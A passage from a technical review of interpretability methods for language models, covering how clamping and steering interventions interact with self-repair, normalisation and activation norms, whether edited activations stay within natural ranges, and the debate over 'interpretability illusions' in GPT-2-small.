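2. Repeat the clamp at several doses between +1 and −1, with at least one close to the clean run. Doses beyond −1 are less informative because responses level off there.
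3. Plot the contribution of each later component against the dose. A slope that begins at the clean run points to an existing connection. A flat stretch followed by a rise suggests a threshold, but it is worth checking whether another component in between is causing the bend.
4. Hold the suspected compensators at their clean outputs and apply the clamp again. The extra damage shows how much they had restored. As a control, do the same with components that barely responded. Gong and colleagues froze the backups they had found in GPT-2-small, and the right name's lead fell sharply.
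5. Clamp each suspected backup alone, then together with the original component. A backup does much more damage in the second case, while an irrelevant component does little in either. This works even for a backup that has no effect in the clean run. Gong and colleagues used the increase in damage to rank all of GPT-2-small's other heads, which takes two runs of the model per head on each prompt, plus two that all heads share. The best method that used only the intact model ranked a known backup above another head in 67% of comparisons, against 94% for theirs.
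6. If several components carry the same signal, clamp them together. Gemma-2-9B has two core neurons and twelve directions that oppose the verdict in the clean run. At dose −3, clamping either neuron alone turned three of the twelve into supporters, while clamping both turned ten. With only one neuron clamped, the other still supplies the signal that the counterweights oppose.
7. For a clamp to zero or to the mean, repeat the measurement with the final normalisation held at its clean scale.

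If the damage stays small both with the compensators frozen and in the joint clamps, the component probably matters little for this task. If the damage grows, the change in the original experiment was small because the network could do without the component, and the direct effect better indicates what the component contributes in ordinary runs.

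## Separating the clamped feature from the change in norm

A clamp usually changes an activation vector's norm as well as its direction. If it makes one component much larger, the next normalisation layer shrinks all the others, and their decline can look like an effect of the clamped feature.

### How a clamp rescales the other features

Most recent language models use a normalisation layer called RMSNorm. It turns entry xᵢ of a vector x with n entries into

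kᵢxᵢ / √(‖x‖²/n + ε),

where kᵢ is a weight learned in training and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε and these weights, only each entry's share of the norm, xᵢ/‖x‖, matters. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean of the entries and then does much the same. All entries share one divisor, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component of a model therefore affects almost every later one.

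Suppose a vector has a component of 10 along the clamped direction v, and the rest of the vector, orthogonal to v, has a length of 30. Its norm is √(10² + 30²) = 31.6. Clamping the component to 50 raises the norm to √(50² + 30²) = 58.3. The rest of the vector is unchanged, but its share of the norm falls from 30/31.6 = 0.95 to 30/58.3 = 0.51. Later parts of the network therefore receive all other features at about 54% of their former strength.

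| Clamp value | Norm | Share of the norm along v | Share in all other directions | Other features, compared with the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 50 | 58.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 54% |
| 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 105% |

The clamped component grows fivefold in the residual stream but only 2.7-fold after normalisation. Doubling the clamp value to 100 would increase the normalised component by only another 12%, because its share of the norm can't exceed 1. A later feature that responds in proportion to its input would therefore seem to level off as the clamp value rises. At a clamp value of 1,000, the other features would keep only 3% of their strength, and later layers would receive almost the same activations for nearly every input. This may partly explain why Claude 3 Sonnet produced nonsense when Templeton and colleagues clamped features at about 100 times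 their maximum.

Clamping the feature to zero shortens the activation vector, so LayerNorm scales the other features up by about 5%. LayerNorm contributes to self-repair through this same rescaling.

### What the rescaling can look like

The most obvious mistake is to take the rescaling for suppression. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 0.6, and its input is 0.8 in the clean run. The clamp to 50 lowers the input to 0.43 and the neuron stops firing, even if no weight connects it to the clamped feature. A clamp to zero can switch on neurons that were just below their thresholds, as if the feature had been inhibiting them. To check, a researcher can measure how the clamp changes the inputs to many unrelated neurons, before their nonlinear functions. Rescaling changes them all by about the same factor, whereas real inhibition should affect some much more than others.

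At the final normalisation layer, the same rescaling looks like a loss of confidence. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, a softmax over the two gives the first token a probability of 88%. Multiplying the difference by 0.54 lowers that probability to 75% without changing which token is more likely.

Some neurons seem to affect the output mainly by changing the norm. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) clamped one last-layer neuron of a GPT-2-medium model at increasingly large values. The neuron has unusually large output weights but adds almost nothing to any particular logit. As the clamp value rose, the divisor in the final LayerNorm rose steeply and the model spread its probability over more tokens, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The researchers compared these effects with those of twenty ordinary neurons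 from the last two layers. They caution that the result doesn't prove the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty, and in some cases a higher value made the model more confident.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the divisor's role by clamping each neuron to its mean twice, once letting the divisor change and once holding it at its clean value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2-small, holding the divisor made no significant difference. For six neurons like the one Gurnee and colleagues had studied, it removed much, and in some cases most, of the effect on the model's loss. These neurons mainly add length, because they write almost entirely in directions that the final weights remove when computing the logits.

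Baroni and colleagues provide further evidence from versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. They replaced the divisors with constants, one normalisation layer at a time, while continuing to train the model. The finished models predict text almost as well as the originals, but their confidence neurons are inactive. These neurons work by changing the norm, so a control that removes that change would remove a real effect. If the clamped feature has another function, however, a drop in confidence may show only that the clamp was large.

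The rescaling can also do general damage, particularly to attention. An attention score is a product of two vectors, one computed at each of two tokens. If a clamp applied at every token shrinks the other features to 54% of their original size, their contribution to the score falls to 0.54² = 29%. A head that split its attention 98% to 2% between two tokens would then split it 76% to 24%. Many heads would gather information less selectively, and the model would do worse on tasks unrelated to the clamped feature.

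### An apparent scaling trend in 17 models

Activation norms differ between models and between layers, so a fixed amount of steering can be strong in one place and weak in another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how this affects comparisons between 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris, they took the mean activation over sentences about it and subtracted the mean over neutral sentences. They then added the resulting direction to the residual stream on neutral prompts.

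The initial procedure used the difference vector at its original length, the same coefficient and relative depth for every model, and the probability of the concept's first token as the measure. The effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This was not a fair test of whether steerability emerges with scale, because the same coefficient produced injections ranging from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. If the direction is roughly perpendicular to the activation, the injection rotates the activation by 7° in one model and 15° in another. Injections this small weaken the other features by less than 4%, so the problem was mainly that the injections differed in size between models.

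In the corrected procedure, the researchers scaled every direction to length one and multiplied it by a fraction of the residual norm. They selected the layer and strength using some of 24 concepts and tested the effect on the rest. They now measured how much the direction raised the log-probability of the concept's words relative to those of a control concept, such as Tokyo for Paris. Steering had a significant effect at every model size, but the trend across sizes was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

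That interval still allows a moderate increase. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of about 0.3. Their trend test also covers only the five Qwen3 models, because the larger models came from several families and had a coarser search over layers and strengths.

The choice of layer and strength could also have produced the opposite story. The researchers counted a concept as passing if its direction favoured the concept, the control concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. With every intervention at two thirds of the model's depth and as long as the residual vector itself, the pass rate looked erratic, or even like a decline:

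| Qwen3 model | Fixed layer and strength | Chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every model worked best at about 80% of its depth, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them.

Wu and colleagues then tried to find out which choice had created the original trend. Using the new measure and all 24 concepts, they combined raw or norm-relative units with a fixed or selected layer and strength. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 with raw units and fixed settings (−0.02 to +0.62), and +0.31 with both corrections (−2.87 to +4.05). The researchers conclude that the trend needed raw units, the original measure and fixed settings together. Their results support this only in part, because all four combinations use the new measure and so don't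 show whether correcting the units alone would have removed the trend. The very wide interval with both corrections also leaves the true slope very uncertain.

Even in comparable units, the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at a low to intermediate value that differed between models, and then fell. At the highest strength tested, the injection was eight times as long as the residual vector, which would leave the other features at about 12% of their strength. Rescaling is therefore a plausible cause of the decline at the highest strengths, but it can't explain every breakdown. Llama-3.1-8B, steered towards Paris at 0.2 of the norm, wrote a fluent story that mentioned the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35 it just repeated "Parisian", although an injection of that size leaves the other features at about 94% of their strength if it is perpendicular to the activation. The direction itself was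 probably the main cause of that repetition.

Wu and colleagues also clamped the individual MLP neurons that responded most selectively to each concept. This degraded the output without making the model bring up the concept, whereas the directions averaged from whole activation vectors did steer the model. Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the researchers picked them. In one representative model, the gap between a neuron's activations with and without its concept was about 6 standard deviations on the data used for selection, but about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the gap on new data was smaller than for made-up concepts.

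These neurons may have little to do with the concepts, but the change in norm could also have contributed to the damage. Raising a neuron's activation from a to c adds (c − a) times its output weights to the residual stream. If those weights are large, even a moderate clamp can make the residual stream vector much longer, so the clamp value alone doesn't determine the size of the intervention.

### Measuring strength relative to the norm

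One remedy is to express the strength of an intervention as a fraction of the norm. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use

h′ = h + q‖h‖v,

where q is the fraction and ‖h‖ is the norm at the token being steered. They tried values of q from 0 to 1 in three models, because a coefficient that was negligible at one site could be overwhelming at another.

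A clamp that moves the component from h·v to c has a relative strength of q = (c − h·v)/‖h‖. In the worked example, the clamp to 50 has a relative strength of 40/31.6 = 1.26 and the clamp to zero has one of −0.32. When an injection is perpendicular to the activation, the other features keep 1/√(1 + q²) of their strength, which is 99.5% at q = 0.1, 89% at 0.5, 71% at 1 and 45% at 2. Measuring strength relative to the norm makes these cases comparable, but it doesn't stop the norm from changing.

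The choice of norm also matters. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) recorded norms at three quarters of the depth of seven models. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Across all the tokens of a prompt, it was between 100% and 479%, largely because norms at the first few tokens can be very different from the rest. An average over all tokens may therefore describe few of them well. Scaling the push to each token's own norm avoids this problem, but makes the push very large in raw units when the first token has an unusually large norm.

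### Holding the norm or the divisor fixed

To remove the change in length, a researcher can apply the clamp and then rescale the whole vector to its original norm:

h″ = (‖h‖/‖h′‖)h′.

The researcher can also rotate the vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this in their experiments on plateaus, to separate the effects of direction from those of magnitude. Let v⊥ be the part of v that is perpendicular to h. Rotating h towards v by an angle θ gives

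h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · v⊥/‖v⊥‖.

The two terms are at right angles to each other, so the squared length is (cos²θ + sin²θ)‖h‖² = ‖h‖² for every θ. In the worked example, a rotation of 40.6° gives a component of 27.1 along v and a length of 16.3 in the other directions. Clamping the component along v to 50 and then restoring the norm gives the same vector. The two methods differ across tokens, because a fixed rotation turns every vector by the same angle, while a clamp turns vectors with small norms further than those with large ones.

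A norm-only control shows what the change in length does without any change in direction:

1. Apply the clamp and record the ratio ‖h′‖/‖h‖ at each token. In the example it is 1.84.
2. Run the input again without the clamp, and multiply h by this ratio at the same layer and tokens.
3. Compare the later features and the output with those of the clean run and the clamped run.

The next normalisation layer removes this rescaling, apart from the effect of ε, but the rescaling still changes the balance between old and new information in the residual stream. If the next layer adds a vector of length 10, that vector is 32% as long as a stream with a norm of 31.6, but only 17% as long as one with a norm of 58.3. The control measures the effects of this change in balance. It doesn't reproduce the fall of the other features to 54%, because their share of the norm stays at 0.95. A matched control does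 reproduce it, by adding length in an unrelated direction.

Holding the divisor at its clean value, as Stolfo and colleagues did in the final layer, prevents the fall itself. These are the results of each method for the worked example:

| Intervention | Component along v | Length in other directions | Along v after normalisation | Other directions after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 10 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
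| Clamp to 50 | 50 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Clamp to 50, norm restored | 27.1 | 16.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Norm-only control | 18.4 | 55.3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Clamp to 50, clean divisor | 50 | 30 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

With the divisor frozen at its clean value, the later component receives a vector 1.84 times as long as any that its normalisation layer would produce. Freezing also leaves out the divisor's response, which is part of the feature's ordinary effect. Baroni and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2-small contributes to the correct token's logit, first with a frozen divisor and then with one that could respond. The average gap between the two estimates was 49% of the average effect, compared with zero in the model without LayerNorm. It is therefore best to report a clamp's effect both with and without a frozen divisor, since the difference is the part that passes through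 normalisation.

### Changing length and direction by the same distance

The damage from a norm-only edit depends on the model and the measure. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) edited Pythia-410M in each layer from 8 to 15, either changing only the length of every token's vector h or rotating it towards a random perpendicular direction. Norms in the model's middle layers are typically between 15 and 25. The scaling factor was 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and the rotation angle was arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)), so both edits moved the vector by the same distance δ.

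They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The loss rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. They also tested whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence in each of 200 pairs, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Without an intervention, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy on the pairs was 89.5%.

| Distance δ | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Accuracy, length changed | Accuracy, direction changed |
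|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |

Small changes in length hardly affected the loss, as expected if normalisation removes most of them. But at δ = 5 they reduced the grammar score by about 20 percentage points, which a researcher measuring only the loss would have missed. Rotations that increased the loss far more barely lowered the grammar score.

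Vardhan and Teja restored the clean LayerNorm outputs in the affected layers, which undid 29.9% of the loss caused by changes in vector length and 13.7% of the loss caused by rotation. They suggest that vector length helps the model track sentence structure, but the correlation between a token's norm and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree was only 0.14. The low grammar scores may also be partly due to the design, which chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten a vector, so the two sentences in a pair may have received opposite changes. A control for a clamp should take its scaling factor from the clamp itself.

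The result for loss held in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which also use LayerNorm. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect the type of normalisation caused the difference, but RMSNorm removes a uniform rescaling just as LayerNorm does, and they tested only one RMSNorm model. They also fixed δ in raw units, so the same distance may have been a larger fraction of the norm in TinyLlama. Researchers therefore have to run a norm-only control in the model they are studying.

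### What angle and norm each contribute to steering

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the feature from the norm in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. Scaling every activation to length one changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any model and dataset. Classifiers given only the norm were 45% to 58% accurate, where chance is 50%, so the norm carries almost no information about these concepts.

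Changing the norm may still do harm. Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering methods in pairs that matched on one property and differed in another. They measured the intended change, as well as perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Comparison | What is the same | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding v until each token reaches a target cosine with v, with or without restoring the norm | Final direction at every token | Norm | At high strength, restoring the norm gave much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy |
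| Adding the same amount of v to every token, with or without restoring the norm | Final direction for a given addition | Norm | Little difference |
| Adding the same amount and restoring the norm, or rotating every token by the same angle | Norm, and the average cosine | How the rotation varies between tokens | At high strength, the fixed rotation gave much higher perplexity |

Restoring the norm mattered in one comparison and hardly at all in another, which is surprising because the norm was the only difference in both. Aparin and Gaintseva point to how the rotation varies between tokens. A possible explanation is that a fixed addition barely rotates a token with an enormous norm, such as one with massive activations, whereas setting a target cosine rotates it as far as any other token. Restoring the norm then shrinks the rest of that token's activation. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test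 this explanation.

In a further experiment, they held the direction fixed and varied only the norm. With w for the direction of everything perpendicular to v, they set each vector to

y = β‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²)w),

where γ is the target cosine and β scales the norm. These are the average perplexities, as multiples of the unsteered model's:

| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
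|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The intended change in behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of β. At a cosine of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, which is the study's main evidence that the norm affects stability. But perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, so the model remained badly damaged. At cosines of 0.1 and 0.3, where the model remains usable, the norm made almost no difference. The angle therefore explains most of the damage as well as the intended effect. The clamp to 50 in the worked example produces a cosine of 0.86, which is beyond the strongest setting in this experiment.

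### What restoring the norm costs

Restoring the norm after the clamp to 50 multiplies the whole vector by 0.54. In the residual stream, this shrinks the length in the other directions from 30 to 16.3, although the clamp itself had left it unchanged. The next normalisation layer gives the same output with or without the rescaling, so the correction doesn't restore the other features' strength in that output.

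The restored and unrestored runs diverge as later layers add to the stream. Suppose again that a layer adds a vector of length 10. In the clean run, this vector is a third as long as the stream's component in the other directions, which has length 30, and 32% as long as the whole stream. Clamping without restoring the norm leaves the first ratio unchanged but lowers the second to 17%. Restoring the norm returns the second ratio to 32% but raises the first to 61%. If a later layer cancels the clamped component, the other features keep their full length of 30 in the unrestored run but stay at 16.3 in the restored one.

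Restoring the norm may have done harm at high strength because it shrank the rest of the vector. If a vector starts perpendicular to v and is rotated at constant norm until its cosine with v is 0.7, its component perpendicular to v shrinks by 29%. Letting the norm grow by 40% would keep that component at its original length, and raising β from 1 to 1.2 gives half of that increase. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that a strongly expressed concept leaves less room for other information within a fixed norm.

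Restoring the original norm also changes the clamped component. A vector with a norm of 31.6 cannot have a component of 50, so restoration reduces the component to 27.1. At another token, where the component also starts at 10 but the length in the other directions is 60, restoration reduces it to 38.9. The researcher clamped the feature instead of adding to it in order to hold it at one value, but after restoration its value varies between tokens.

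A smaller clamp reduces both disturbances. Clamping the component to 15 instead of 50 leaves the other features at 94% of their strength without any correction, and restoring the norm would shorten them by only 6%. If the effect appears only at 50, the researcher can compare the ordinary clamp with the restored-norm and frozen-divisor versions. An effect that disappears with the frozen divisor depends on the rescaling, even if it persists when the norm is restored.

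## Checking whether the clamped state could occur naturally

A clamp can leave the norm almost unchanged and still produce an activation vector that no input would produce. If later layers handle that vector in a way they never handle vectors from real inputs, the experiment shows something the network can do, but not how it normally works.

### Normal values in an impossible combination

Checking that the clamp value is normal for the clamped component isn't enough, because components can depend on each other. Suppose two neurons almost always have the same activation, somewhere between 0 and 10. Clamping the first to 9 keeps it within its range, but at a token where the second is at 1, this creates the pair (9, 1), which no input produces without the clamp.

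Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen without any such link between the two values. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a point c, and include c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives c + (r, r). This point is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. If the activations were spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten would land outside it.

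The proof extends to any number of dimensions. Some swaps leave the natural set unless it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex sets (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do. The same condition applies to clamping to a constant, which gives every token a value that some other token had. The proof shows only that some swaps leave the set. The number that leave, how far they go and whether later layers react differently depend on the network.

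### A flip through a normally silent unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which leaving the natural set does matter. An activation h with four entries feeds into three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the sum is above zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention uses a common steering method, adding this difference to the class-B activations.

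| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

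The edit flips both cases to class A. In case 1 it works through u₃, which is inactive for all four natural activations. In case 2 it works through u₁, which is also active for one of the natural class-A activations. Someone who looked only at the output would count both flips as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited vector onto the convex hull of class A's natural activations, the set of all their weighted averages. The flip then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But the hull here is the line segment from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the closest point on it to each edited vector is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). There, u₁ = 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, u₂ = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and u₃ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the network assigns the average of its two class-A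 activations to class B.

The projection therefore also cancels the flip in case 2, even though that flip used a natural pathway. A flip that disappears under projection is not evidence of a hidden pathway, because a convex hull also includes points in the gaps between natural activations, and the network may respond differently to those points.

Case 2 isn't entirely natural either. Its u₁ is positive only because h₄ is 0.5, whereas h₄ is 0 for both class-A activations. Class A normally activates this unit through a different combination of inputs.

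### When an unnatural state matters

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations of the class it is meant to imitate. Divergence is harmless to a claim about a later computation if that computation gives the same result with and without the divergence. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, adding any vector v for which Wv = 0 does not change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh.

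For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of a component, so that 2 and 8 have the same effect. Suppose also that in real inputs, 8 always occurs with a high value of another feature and 2 never does. Clamping the component from 8 to 2 then produces a new combination but leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't undermine the claim that only the sign matters for the output, but it may undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, where the difference between 2 and 8 could still be present.

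Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive for natural activations in the same context but affects behaviour under the clamp. The unit u₃ is one. A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues illustrate by giving their network a third class and a context value z. The class with the highest score wins, and a tie goes to the class listed first:

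| Class | Score | B, case 1, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | u₃ + z − 1 | z − 0.5 |

The edit produces class A, as intended, when z is no higher than 0.75, and class C when z is higher. In natural runs u₃ is 0, so C needs a z above 1.25 to beat B. When z is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore produces C, which none of the natural activations would produce in the same context. (The paper puts the upper end of this range at 1, where C's natural score turns positive, but C also has to beat B's constant 0.25.) Tests with z below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

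### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real language models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set have to move to turn it into another set. They compared edited activations with natural ones, and as a baseline compared natural activations with each other. They did this for three methods:

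- adding a mean difference, in a task where Llama-3-8B-Instruct keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity;
- replacing 2,000 activations of the same model with their SAE reconstructions;
- swapping directions found by a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions so that swapping the components along them changes the output in the intended way.

In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. The SAE test involved no clamp and left out the error term, so it measured only reconstruction error and gives limited evidence about clamping SAE features.

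Researchers can reduce divergence by penalising it while searching for a direction. For each edited activation, they collect natural activations that have the properties the edit is supposed to produce, and average them. An extra term in the training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, penalises edited activations for being far from this average or pointing in a different direction from it. When Grant and colleagues added a small amount of this loss to DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters, the earth mover's distance fell and the edits still changed the output as intended.

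They tested a modified version on synthetic data with ten classes, which differed along two known dimensions. With the usual objective, the earth mover's distance along those dimensions was 0.032. With the new loss alone, it was 0.007, and the edits produced the intended class slightly more often (99.9% instead of 99.7%). The directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Over 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the directions transferred.

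The loss doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The target of the loss is an average of natural activations, but as the midpoint in the small network shows, such an average may not be a natural state for the model. The loss also helps only with finding a direction. It doesn't make a clamp along an existing direction, such as one from an SAE, more natural.

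### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues think a hidden pathway explains the effect of the MLP direction that seemed to carry the names' positions. They describe such a direction as the sum of a disconnected direction, which never affects the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies between natural inputs.

The simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first entry is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher replaces the activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the one from a run on 5. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5, although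 the entry that carries the signal is still 1.

To test for this in a real MLP layer, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights map to zero and a remainder, then patched along the remainder alone. If the direction works because the network normally uses it, the remainder should work about as well as the full direction. In GPT-2-small, each MLP layer's output weights map 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the layer's output.

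These results are for the task of naming who receives an object. The first measure is how much the right name's lead over the wrong one falls on average, as a percentage of the original lead. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| Activation replaced | Fall in the lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
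| The same without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole layer helped the model slightly, but replacing one direction within it cut the lead almost in half. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, lost little of its effect under the same test.

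In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, the method that found these directions. They argue that natural activations generally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They see this as a fact about the geometry of the representation, which interpretability methods ought to be able to discover.

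They support this with the copying network. Makelov and colleagues call the third entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), the genuine one. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test too.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. The formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. (The reply says rescaling should widen the gap instead.) But the disputed direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also gives 5 after rescaling. The copying network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction, whichever one the researcher started with. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in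 this network, though it can in GPT-2-small, where the output weights preserve 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2-small. The model gets 91.6% of the answers right without an edit, so they see an edit that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in the lead can be misleading. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead halves but the prediction stays the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the lead in this task averages about 3.5 logits. Lowering it by 46.7% cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter a good deal without flipping the answer on its own.

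Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on recalling facts. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that many directions could turn one given answer into another, and that a direction fitted to one pair probably wouldn't work for others.

The two teams agree more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2-small and found that swapping the best direction had the intended effect in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in the copying network, since rotating its middle layer would exchange the roles of the genuine and disputed directions. In a transformer, though, such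 a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Clamping a direction can change a network's answer through a dormant pathway, one that is inactive in ordinary runs. This is a real finding about the network if the claim is only that an edit along the direction can change the answer. But a claim that the network uses the direction in ordinary runs requires the edit to work through something that varies in those runs.

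### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt produces the same activation as steering does. This probability is over the random weights from which training starts.

Prompts up to a given length can produce only finitely many activations, so almost every point in the continuous activation space is one that none of these prompts produces. If a model uses smooth functions such as GELU, the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one is a function of the weights that equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two activations differ.

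They prove this first for random steering vectors and then for differences between the mean activations of two groups of prompts. A third theorem covers a vector chosen to make the steered activation equal to a natural one at some token. Even then, the steered and natural runs almost surely differ at the next token. This suggests that in patching, too, an activation copied whole from a real run may not fit the tokens around it. The theorems are about adding a vector, but the counting argument suggests that most clamps would also produce activations that never occur naturally.

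A steered activation that doesn't exactly match any natural activation may still be very close to one. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than six decimal places, but it is always within 0.0000005 of a number that has six. The theorem applies even to a steering vector a billionth as long as the activation, which could hardly change the model's behaviour, so it can't distinguish a harmless edit from a harmful one. It also doesn't cover rounding when computers store activations with limited precision. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones for future work.

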